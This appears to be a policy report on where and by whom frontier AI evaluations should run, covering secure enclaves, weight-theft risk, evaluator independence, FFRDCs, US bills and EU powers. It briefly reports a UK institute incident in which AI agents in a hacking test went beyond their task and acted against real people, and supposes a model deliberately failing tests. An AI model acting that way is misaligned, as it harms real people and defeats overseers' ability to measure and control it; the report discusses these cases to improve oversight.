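Once someone steals a copy of the weights, the developer cannot get it back. According to the policy research organization RAND (2024), to use the copy a thief needs only the computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights may reveal. RAND knows of one or possibly two leaks of weights from models that were among the most advanced in the world at the time.

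A test becomes much less useful once its questions get into a model's training data, because the model may score well just from having seen them. This can happen by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in about half of the 31 models they tested. A developer could also train a model to refuse the exact dangerous requests in a safety test, while it still answers the same requests when they are reworded.

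Evaluators could prevent this by running the model on their own machines. But Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

### Four places to run a test

| Arrangement | Where the weights are | Who could see the tests | Who must trust whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote queries | The developer's servers | The developer | The evaluator trusts the developer not to keep the questions or swap the model |
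| Work on the developer's premises | The developer's machines | Usually the developer | The developer trusts the visitors with its know-how, and they trust its machines |
| Copy on a government machine | The laboratory | Laboratory staff | Both trust the laboratory |
| Secure enclave | Encrypted memory on a machine that either side or a third party hosts | Only the evaluator, if the enclave works | Both trust the chipmaker and the software they approved |

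The evaluator can test the model remotely through the developer's API. This poses little risk to the developer, although someone who collected enough answers could train an imitation of the model. But the evaluator has to show the developer every question it uses. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions, but the evaluator can't easily check that the developer complies or that the answers came from the right model. The evaluator can limit the damage by holding some questions in reserve.

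**The developer's premises.** Outside researchers visit the developer and run their tests on its machines. They can study the model closely without a copy leaving the building, but the developer's staff administer the machines and could read the tests. The developer's main worry is what the visitors learn. A later RAND report notes that a company's technical insights are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The developer can restrict what visitors see, as OpenAI did with the investigators of the Hugging Face breach, but that also limits what they can find.

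**The tests can run on a government machine.** The developer sends an encrypted copy of the weights to a laboratory, which decrypts it, loads the model and deletes the copy when the work ends. Outside researchers can then run tests that the developer never sees. Livermore already hosts a similar but smaller testbed, where, according to FedScoop, utilities, vendors and research organizations upload AI models, attack them and measure how easily they can be manipulated. It serves the energy sector, so it is not evidence that a developer would upload a frontier model.

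The security of both the weights and the tests depends heavily on which network holds them. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that nuclear weapons systems run on closed networks with no outside connection, while AI training and scientific modeling often take place in less restricted parts of the same laboratories. Closed networks can still be attacked, but open ones are easier to reach. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November 2026 hackers breached an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A person familiar with the matter said the disruption hadn't affected classified systems.

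### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. It depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The chip uses these numbers to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory.

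Encryption alone wouldn't reassure an evaluator, because the software inside the enclave could send the questions to the developer. The chip therefore computes a fingerprint of all the software it has loaded and signs it, producing a statement called an attestation. If the source code is public, anyone can rebuild the software, compute its fingerprint and check whether the two match. Changing a single line of code would change the fingerprint.

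Trask and colleagues use PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined, to turn these guarantees into a test that keeps both sides' secrets:

1. One party starts the enclave, usually on a rented cloud computer. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
2. Both parties ask for the attestation and check it.
3. If necessary, each supplies a fake version of its model or test, so that the other can write code that will work with the real one.
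4. The developer uploads its weights and code, and the evaluator uploads its questions and code.
5. Each party reviews and approves the other's code.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the parties agreed should get them, and shuts down.

The developer's code may also contain trade secrets, which the code review could expose. PySyft therefore lets each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. A hidden line could multiply two grids of numbers, for instance, but it couldn't open a network connection.

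According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud company and the chipmaker would have to collude to break these guarantees, though they acknowledge that a flaw in any layer of the software could also break them. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that makers of commercial AI chips don't design their protections to withstand physical attacks. Whoever houses the machine therefore still needs to be trustworthy.

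### What the pilots achieved

Anthropic, the British institute and OpenMined ran the first pilot in 2024, using a small public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the other 96% of the time preparing and approving the computation. The outside researcher could see the model's architecture, which a developer would not accept for a closed model.

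*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, another public model, and added a public registry of attested results. The registry is meant to let users check that the model they are using is one that passed. Without such a check, a developer could submit a well-behaved model for testing and sell a different one.

The first test with real secrets on both sides was announced in August 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, brought prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the model with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary,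 frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses.

The model ran on a single Nvidia accelerator with 80 GB of memory, which can hold at most 40 billion parameters at 16 bits each, one twenty-fifth the size of a trillion-parameter model. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown below 5%, but they take this figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and don't report measuring it. Their paper gives no scores, so it is evidence about the method and not about Gemini's safety.

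Several protections were incomplete. Google's code for running the model used proprietary components that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI knowingly went ahead without being able to inspect all of the code. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the cloud's operating software and reproduce its fingerprint exactly, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

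Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the software. AVERI's prompts were much less likely to leak accidentally into training data than with an ordinary API, but AVERI still had to rely largely on Google not to read them deliberately. A national laboratory could partly fix this by hosting the enclave, because the developer would no longer control the machine.

Google had its own reason to take a test it couldn't see, because a developer with a good model benefits when nobody can dismiss its score as the result of a leaked benchmark. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a leaked benchmark to an exam whose questions the student has already seen.

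CAISI signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined in March 2026, five months before Google announced its pilot. CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft and its successors to study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) names no developer or model. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards, and gives AI's effect on workers' productivity as an example of something to measure. The agreement lets CAISI learn the technology but doesn't commit any developer to using it.

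A trillion-parameter model would have to be spread over many such accelerators, which would constantly exchange data. The timing of these exchanges might reveal something about the model's design even if the data were encrypted. The 2024 pilot's paper lists this as an unsolved problem. Newer hardware may help, since one node of Oak Ridge's Lux has just enough memory to hold such a model. However, Lux uses AMD accelerators, while both the 2024 and 2026 pilots used Nvidia's.

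Commercial use is growing. In 2024, RAND considered enclaves for AI promising but not ready for production. By June 2026, Google and Apple had built a platform for running AI models on this principle, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). Both authors work for Google, which sells the service.

### How secure is a national laboratory?

RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) are a shared scale for rating how well an organization protects weights. RAND based them on interviews with 32 experts and defined each level by the attackers it should stop.

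| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, copies monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, interfaces that make copying difficult |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Secure enclaves, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
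| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top secret intelligence |

No national laboratory appears to have a public rating on this scale, so we can only infer what level one would meet. A classified laboratory network already has isolation, guards and cleared staff, so it might meet most of SL4 and part of SL5. It could still lack measures specific to AI, such as making every answer take the same time so that attackers learn nothing from the delay. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It also listed several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that had suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security.

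An open supercomputer would probably not meet SL3. Many outside users run their own code on it, and SL3 requires as few people and as little code as possible near the weights. A laboratory could reserve a separate section of the machine for closed models, but this would make the machine less flexible.

Developers may not be much more secure themselves. In *Security*, a talk about protecting data centers and weights, a specialist estimated that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. If so, a classified laboratory could protect its copy of the weights better than the developer protects the original.

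A second copy of the weights still adds risk, however well the laboratory guards it. Suppose thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer and a 1% chance of stealing them from the laboratory. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft each year is 5.95%. The developer has to decide whether the research is worth the extra 0.95 percentage points of risk.

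A draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues could keep this extra risk small while allowing deep access. They wrote it for a task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The standard puts the weights in an isolated section of a network with no outside connection, and physically limits how fast data can leave that section. Fine-tuning and work on the model's internals happen inside, where only code that has passed testing and has an approved signature can run.

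The speed limit on outgoing data gives guards time to notice a theft. Suppose the limit is 10 kilobytes per second, enough for about 2,500 tokens of ordinary text a second. By a rough calculation, copying the 2 TB of a trillion-parameter model would take more than six years, and even a version compressed to 223 GB would take over eight months.

The limit also affects researchers. A model with 80 layers that each produce 8,192 numbers per token generates about 1.3 megabytes of activations per token, which would take over two minutes to export. Researchers would have to analyze activations inside the protected section and take out only their conclusions.

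### What classification costs

A classified network protects the weights best, but it excludes most of the people who might study them. Normally only American citizens can get a security clearance, and the government must investigate them and agree that they need access. Few academics have a clearance, and many AI research groups include foreign members, so a laboratory could easily end up with no independent researchers to study the model.

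Secrecy also weakens the checks on government evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists objects that under the June 2026 executive order, the NSA director both helps set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. The Federation proposes using defense FFRDCs such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors, because they already have secure facilities and technical staff. This would add expertise but not public scrutiny, because the assessors couldn't publish classified findings either.

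How much a team can publish depends on what it studies. If a model correctly answered 17 of 20 secret questions about weapon design, a hostile government might learn from the score alone whether to rely on the model. A finding that the model deliberately failed ordinary programming tests would contain no weapons secrets, but officials would still have to review it before it left the network, and an official who disliked it could delay its release.

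Researchers without clearances could take part indirectly by developing an experiment on an open-weight model, giving the code to cleared staff to run on the closed model, and receiving the results after review. This arrangement works best when researchers know exactly what they want to measure, and badly for exploratory research, because they couldn't read a strange transcript and follow it up right away.

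### Matching the arrangement to the research

Remote queries are good enough for many evaluations, including those of models with safeguards removed, and are the quickest to arrange before a release. Evaluators who want to reuse a secret benchmark on many models benefit most from an enclave. A copy at a laboratory suits months of fine-tuning or work on activations. The developer's premises are probably the best place to study training data and internal logs, which are hard to separate from the company's other secrets. Classified networks are worth the trouble mainly for tests that use secret knowledge, or for models that the developer won't lend on any other terms.

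Developers can fairly object that government evaluators make mistakes. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during a hacking test. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, then tightened internet controls and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The incident involved agents going beyond their task, not stolen weights, and an isolated network would have blocked their internet access. But it gives developers a reason to inspect a host's procedures before lending it a model.

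Developers may also fear that the government will examine the weights or keep a copy. An enclave would stop a laboratory's administrators from simply opening the files. It offers less protection against a government that has the machine in its own building and the skill to attack the hardware. A developer that doesn't trust the government at all should host the enclave somewhere else.

Researchers complain that enclaves make exploration slow. If each experiment took 27 minutes to prepare and approve, as in the 2024 pilot, 50 experiments would need more than 22 hours of meetings. The parties could reduce this time by approving a set of operations in advance and letting researchers combine them freely. However, Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might combine individually harmless operations to extract data, so someone would have to check the combinations too.

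When tests are secret, the developer and the public also have to trust the evaluator. If AVERI reported that Gemini had failed a prompt that nobody else could read, Google couldn't tell whether the model was dangerous or the prompt was badly written. The evaluator could publish a sample of the questions and let another evaluator inspect the rest. Others could then judge whether the test was fair, but the evaluator would have to spend time and money replacing the published questions before the next test.

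## Who should run the evaluations so that the results are believed?

When test questions are secret, outsiders can't check the results, so they have to decide whether to trust the evaluator. A government evaluator isn't automatically more trustworthy than a private one, because it may need the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model and may answer to politicians who would prefer a particular result. Its independence depends mainly on who chooses the questions, who pays, who can end access to the model, who decides what to publish, and what protects a researcher who disagrees.

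### Five tests of independence

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage of AVERI and more than 40 coauthors, is the most detailed recent proposal for auditing AI developers. Several coauthors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would gain from more auditing but would also have to follow the proposal's stricter rules.

Even an honest evaluator can miss dangers if it answers only the developer's questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors set their own measures and success criteria and be free to widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected. It also recommends pre-registration, or writing down the questions and criteria before seeing any results. Widening an inquiry can conflict with pre-registration because it departs from the registered plan. Scientists usually handle this by reporting unplanned findings separately.

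An evaluator's pay shouldn't depend on the result, and AEF-1, a set of AI evaluation standards from the AI Evaluator Forum, includes this rule. But an evaluator on a flat fee still wants the developer to hire it again. In other fields, a client often counts as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. A firm whose only clients were the five developers with CAISI agreements would get 20% of its fees from each if they all paid the same amount. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that AI auditors may need a higher limit.

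A percentage can also hide dependence inside a large institution. If a national laboratory with a $1 billion budget received $50 million from one developer, the share would be only 5%, but the money might pay for the laboratory's entire AI group.

Individuals have financial interests too, since many AI experts own shares in developers. Under the proposal, a lead auditor could not hold a direct stake in the company under audit, and everyone else on the team would disclose theirs. People would also have to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. Because few people have the necessary skills, recent employees could still work on narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

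A developer that controls access to its model can influence an evaluator without paying it. If the developer can withdraw access after a bad result, the evaluator has a reason to avoid bad results. A long contract reduces this pressure, and a legal duty to provide access would mostly remove it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* would let the developer correct factual errors and respond to draft conclusions, but not control the conclusions. The final record would include the developer's objections and the auditor's answers. The public might get a redacted version, while the developer's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full one. Both versions would list what the auditor did not examine and why, including any refusal of access. A government host has to meet the same standard, because an official can block a finding as easily as a company can.

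An evaluator could pass all of these tests and still do shallow work. The proposal therefore grades thoroughness separately, on four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer, but levels 3 and 4 are not feasible yet.

### What protects a researcher who disagrees?

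On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out, but gave no further details.

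The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

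The public evidence doesn't establish who is right. OpenAI hasn't identified the information or the policy, and only the researchers themselves have said they were careful. An employee who gives trade secrets to an outsider without permission may deserve dismissal, whatever the motive.

The case is a problem for evaluators even if OpenAI is right. Outside investigators with a few days in a company's offices depend on employees to tell them where to look. An employee who has seen a colleague lose a job over contact with METR may answer only what is asked. The three researchers feared this effect and said that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

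California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. It doesn't list private evaluators among those recipients. An OpenAI employee could therefore have more legal protection when reporting a danger to the attorney general than when explaining it to a private evaluator such as METR.

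Outside researchers also need protection from developers, who could close their accounts or sue them for trying to break a model's safeguards, since this may violate the terms of use. A safe harbor is a promise, in law or in a contract, that developers won't do this to people who do honest safety work and follow agreed rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* asks governments and developers to create narrow safe harbors for auditors who follow established best practices, without leaving a gap in liability. Someone harmed by a careless test should presumably still be able to seek compensation.

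Whoever defines best practice would have a lot of power over a safe harbor. If a developer could declare that good practice means asking permission first, the protection would be worth little. Safe harbors also don't provide access, and they wouldn't ordinarily protect an employee from dismissal.

### Six possible hosts

The table compares six bodies that might run evaluations. It leaves out the test of who can end access because the answer is the same for all of them. As long as testing is voluntary, the developer can stop providing a closed model, subject to any contract it has signed.

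| Host | Who chooses the questions | Who pays | Who decides on publication | Protection for dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Its staff, within the administration's priorities | Congress | The administration | Federal whistleblower law |
| DOE laboratory | DOE, the laboratory and any partner | DOE, sometimes with the developer | Depends on the contract | Whistleblower law for contractors |
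| Defense FFRDC | Mainly its sponsor | Mainly its sponsor | Mainly its sponsor | Whistleblower law for contractors |
| NSA | Its leadership and other agencies | Congress | The government, with most results classified | Inspectors general and congressional committees |
| University or nonprofit on a government machine | The researchers | Grants or donations | The researchers, unless they have agreed to a veto | Tenure for some, and the contractor law under a federal grant |
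| Proposed national AI laboratory | Commerce, with proposals from researchers | Congress, through Commerce | Depends on its agreement with Commerce | Whistleblower law for contractors |

The whistleblower laws cover reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety, but they don't give scientists a general right to publish. Contractor employees can go to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials, but the statute doesn't list journalists. A CAISI employee has somewhat more freedom to speak publicly, but not about classified information or anything else a law forbids disclosing, which could include a developer's trade secrets. A scientist at any of these bodies who found a serious danger could probably tell a congressional committee safely, but might be unable to tell other scientists.

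CAISI has expertise and doesn't need developers' money, but the White House influences its agenda. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) assigned it to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. The plan also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. It is reasonable to study whether Chinese models repeat propaganda, but nobody assigned CAISI to run comparable tests on American models.

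The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes an apparent broader shift in federal priorities from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, toward security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. A government evaluator could follow these priorities in good faith and never test whether a model deceives its users.

The NSA is probably the best qualified of the six to judge a model's hacking ability. Its classified benchmarking under Executive Order 14409 may be a good way to warn the government, but it can't persuade the public of much, because outsiders can't see the benchmark or the score.

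Universities and nonprofits are the most credible hosts for work meant for the public, because their researchers can choose the question and publish the answer. But they have the least power to get access to a closed model, and a developer could demand a veto in exchange for access. Tenure protects only some of the people involved. A graduate student whose next job might be at OpenAI could hesitate to criticize its model.

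Evaluations that depend on nuclear secrets need a different host. The DOE weapons laboratories have the knowledge, and Los Alamos and Livermore already review each other's work on nuclear weapons. A second laboratory could similarly check an AI evaluation that the public can't see. This would catch technical mistakes, but both laboratories would still answer to the same department.

### The rules that bind an FFRDC

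A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) can see government secrets and companies' confidential data that an ordinary contractor would not normally receive. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for contracts, therefore requires it to act in the public interest and be free of organizational conflicts of interest. An organization has such a conflict when its other business could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage over competitors. For example, a contractor that sold safety software to OpenAI would have a conflict if it also tested OpenAI's models for the government.

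According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) must be either an autonomous organization or a clearly separate unit of its parent, and it must disclose its affairs to its main sponsor. The sponsoring agreement sets out how the center will remain independent and can last up to five years before renewal.

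These rules mainly protect the government as a customer. The center must be open with its sponsor, but the rules don't require it to publish its findings. The sponsoring agreement determines whether the center may work for others, including private companies.

A lab's status as an FFRDC does not show that it is independent of AI developers. Los Alamos and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which the Defense Department sponsors, are both FFRDCs, yet Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models and works with the company on safety. The Federation's claim that defense centers don't depend on developers' money may well be correct, but it rests on those centers' particular agreements, not on a rule that keeps every FFRDC away from AI companies.

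### The Federation's three proposals

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed using defense FFRDCs to check the NSA's work under the executive order. The NSA's director helps set the standard for covered models and also applies it, so nobody outside can catch an error. The Defense Department would designate FFRDCs as third-party assessors, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this to FedRAMP, the program for approving cloud services for government use.

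Besides Lincoln Laboratory, the Federation's candidates include centers run by MITRE, Carnegie Mellon University and the Institute for Defense Analyses. It considers the extra cost manageable because these centers already work under defense contracts. NIST would separately publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to models.

The proposal would separate the two roles less than it appears to. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors, and the NSA sponsors the IDA center on the list. The Federation counts existing relationships with these agencies as an advantage. These relationships would help the assessors start quickly, but an assessor might hesitate to tell its sponsor that a benchmark is flawed. An FFRDC sponsored by another department would be a better check, if it had enough people with the right clearances.

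The Federation of American Scientists has also proposed a National AI Laboratory, a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) at the Department of Commerce. It would study how to measure AI models, test them for security problems, develop standards and advise on export controls. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would oversee it. The Federation says new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times the cap. An FFRDC isn't bound by that cap and could attract people who want to publish.

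A small version with dozens of staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, several times CAISI's allocation. For the full version, the Federation points to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Neither version would train frontier models from scratch, but testing existing models would still take millions of dollars' worth of computing a year, which a DOE laboratory might be able to supply.

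Setting up the laboratory would be slow. Commerce would have to show that no existing body can meet the need, publish at least three notices over 90 days and choose a contractor. Recent FFRDCs have opened about 18 months after they were first announced. At that pace, a laboratory announced in January 2027 would open around July 2028. By then, developers would probably have replaced today's models several times.

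The choice of Commerce is a more serious problem. The Federation presents the laboratory partly as a tool for promoting American AI exports, and a finding that an American model is unsafe would hurt exports. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974, partly because critics thought its promotion of the industry had weakened its regulation. The proposed laboratory's conflict would be milder because it wouldn't regulate anyone, but its reports would still pass through a department with a stake in the findings.

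The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes furthest in separating developers from their auditors. Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job. Developers couldn't shop for a friendly auditor, and auditors wouldn't lose future work for displeasing a developer.

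The fees would be opt-in, however, so a developer might leave after a bad report. The clearinghouse would also need someone to monitor audit quality. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The new body could inspect audits and remove an auditor's accreditation.

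### Bills in Congress

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing program at DOE and require developers of the most advanced models to take part. DOE could demand material such as the code, training data and weights. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

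The bill would therefore solve the access problem that voluntary schemes leave open. A laboratory could publish unfavorable results without worrying that the developer would withhold its next model. But compulsory access alone wouldn't give independent researchers a place in the program or a right to publish. DOE would also be testing companies that have given its laboratories tools and computing credits.

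Bills from 2026 take other approaches. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, according to De Mooy. The bill could support private auditors without moving testing to DOE. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress, and these notifications could help evaluators choose what to investigate.

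A 2026 bill published by the Senate Commerce Committee would keep AI standards and evaluation tools voluntary. It would also widen the authority to hire technical experts, which might ease the pay problem at bodies such as CAISI without creating a new laboratory.

None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Democrats will control both houses, but the bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

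### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, with access like an employee's. This is one of his five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic had already voluntarily committed to embedded evaluators in September and says it has begun working with them.

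An embedded evaluator could see a model that the company uses only internally, the logs of an incident or a disagreement among its engineers. The evaluator could also notice a problem during training instead of three weeks before release. A government laboratory could miss all of this even if it had a copy of the weights and studied the finished model in detail.

Embedding evaluators at a developer doesn't by itself make them independent. If another organization employs them, the developer can't fire them, but under a voluntary scheme it can still cancel their access. Evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff for months may also come to sympathize with them. They would still rely on those employees for information, so the OpenAI dismissals are relevant here too.

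Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the AI industry police itself. He accepts that competition can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slowed everyone might preserve its lead. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't show that embedded evaluators wouldn't work. Karpf was responding to Amodei's first essay in September, before the November outline for legislation. His objection would be much weaker if a law gave evaluators access and let someone outside the industry appoint them.

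Embedded evaluators and a government laboratory could also complement each other. An evaluator who saw worrying behavior at the company could ask for a copy of that version of the model to be sent to the laboratory, where a second team could try to reproduce the result. Without this check, if the company disputed the finding, the public would have only the evaluator's account and the company's to compare.

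### Britain's institute and the European Union's powers

The UK AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation. It is part of a government department and isn't a regulator, so it can't order a developer to hand over a model. It can offer skilled staff and priority access to public supercomputers. It still does well on financial independence, because its money comes from the government rather than the companies it tests.

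The institute's publication record is better than CAISI's recent one, but uneven. In May 2024 it published results for five models without naming them, so readers learned something about AI in general but got no help choosing a product. In later reports on OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Mythos 5, it named both model and developer. The institute also disclosed a failure of its own, in which agents in one of its hacking tests acted against real people. That disclosure makes its other reports somewhat more believable, since an organization that only wanted to look good would have kept quiet.

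The European Union has legal powers instead. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the information from the developer isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

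These powers have applied only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how well they work. On paper, they make Europe much better able than Britain or the United States to deal with a developer that wants to end a test early. The experts must also be independent of AI companies. But Article 92 lets the Commission decide when to open an evaluation and whom to appoint, so a university group can't use it to demand access to a model.

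Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish what it finds, and confidentiality rules protect developers' trade secrets. Europe could therefore have stronger access to models than Britain but publish less about them. A developer could also delay a model's release in Europe, which would probably keep it out of the Commission's reach while Americans were already using it.

The two approaches suit different tasks. A regulator that suspects a developer of hiding something needs compulsory powers, while a research institute that wants engineers to explain a puzzling result may learn more from people who agreed to help. A country could have both, provided the regulator didn't use the institute's informal conversations as evidence, which would discourage developers from talking.

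### Can politicians steer a government host?

The best objection to any government host is that whoever runs the government can influence it. Much of the evidence comes from the Trump administration's conduct, including the pause in CAISI's public reports and the request that its officials report informally to the White House. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes the center as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but the president can direct the department's leaders.

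Freedom of information law hasn't made the process more transparent either. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents.

Two think tanks add concerns about motive. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies, contradictory policies and susceptibility to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's oversight of AI. CSIS thinks the delay and softening of the June order support the view that technology executives have great influence over the White House. If so, a developer that wanted to pressure a laboratory might be able to do it through the White House.

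Officials can mislead the public even if every number they publish is accurate. They can test Chinese models for propaganda but not American ones, or publish favorable reports and withhold the rest. This is hard to detect because outsiders can't easily tell which tests were never run.

One reply is that the alternatives have the same problem, since a developer can also steer its own evaluators and profits directly from a good result. Government bodies at least have inspectors general and congressional committees to watch them. Even Ted Budd, a senator from the president's party, asked CAISI to resume its reports, but the center still wasn't publishing its research in November, according to the Associated Press.

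The work could also go to a body at arm's length from politicians. In an Institute for Defense Analyses paper that the Federation of American Scientists cites, experts said the best sponsors of federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) set the research objectives and let the laboratory decide how to meet them. This would make it harder for an official to alter a method after seeing a result, but the official could still choose a harmless objective or decline to renew the contract.

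Congress could try to create an independent agency, but recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the legal protection for such agencies' independence. Garcia and Siegel Singh cite *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' deference to agencies on unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to remove members of an independent commission. They expect these rulings to erode neutral technical oversight by agencies, so they favor private auditors under a federal clearinghouse. Under their proposal, though, political appointees could still influence which auditors the clearinghouse accredits.

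The most convincing answer is to limit the government's role. A national laboratory could supply the computing power and guard the model weights, while university researchers chose the questions and published the results. Officials could still refuse them computing time or delay a paper for security review, but the researchers would work for someone else and could complain publicly. A government would also find it harder to suppress a result if several groups in different countries could test the same model.

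This arrangement wouldn't work for tests that depend on classified knowledge, where the government has to do more of the work itself. But officials could usually disclose that a test took place, which organization ran it and whether anyone withheld the result. Congress and outside researchers would at least know which missing reports to ask about.

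## What should a workable agreement contain?

If a national laboratory guards a model's weights while outside researchers choose the research questions, the laboratory needs one contract with the developer and another with the researchers. No laboratory or developer has adopted the design proposed below. It borrows terms from contracts that DOE, its laboratories and AI companies already use, and adds new ones where those contracts have failed.

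### Two linked contracts

The developer and the laboratory sign a CRADA as a master agreement covering the developer's current and future models. The researchers' university signs a standard user agreement with the laboratory, and outside scientists decide which projects to accept. The developer and the university have no contract with each other, so the developer can't ask the university for a veto in return for access, and the university isn't responsible for weights it never holds.

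DOE's existing contracts divide in a similar way. In IBM's chart of them, joint research with laboratory staff leads to a CRADA, while a user who needs only incidental help signs a user agreement. Separate contracts also simplify funding. A laboratory can't pay its CRADA partners, but the researchers wouldn't be partners, so a federal grant could cover their wages.

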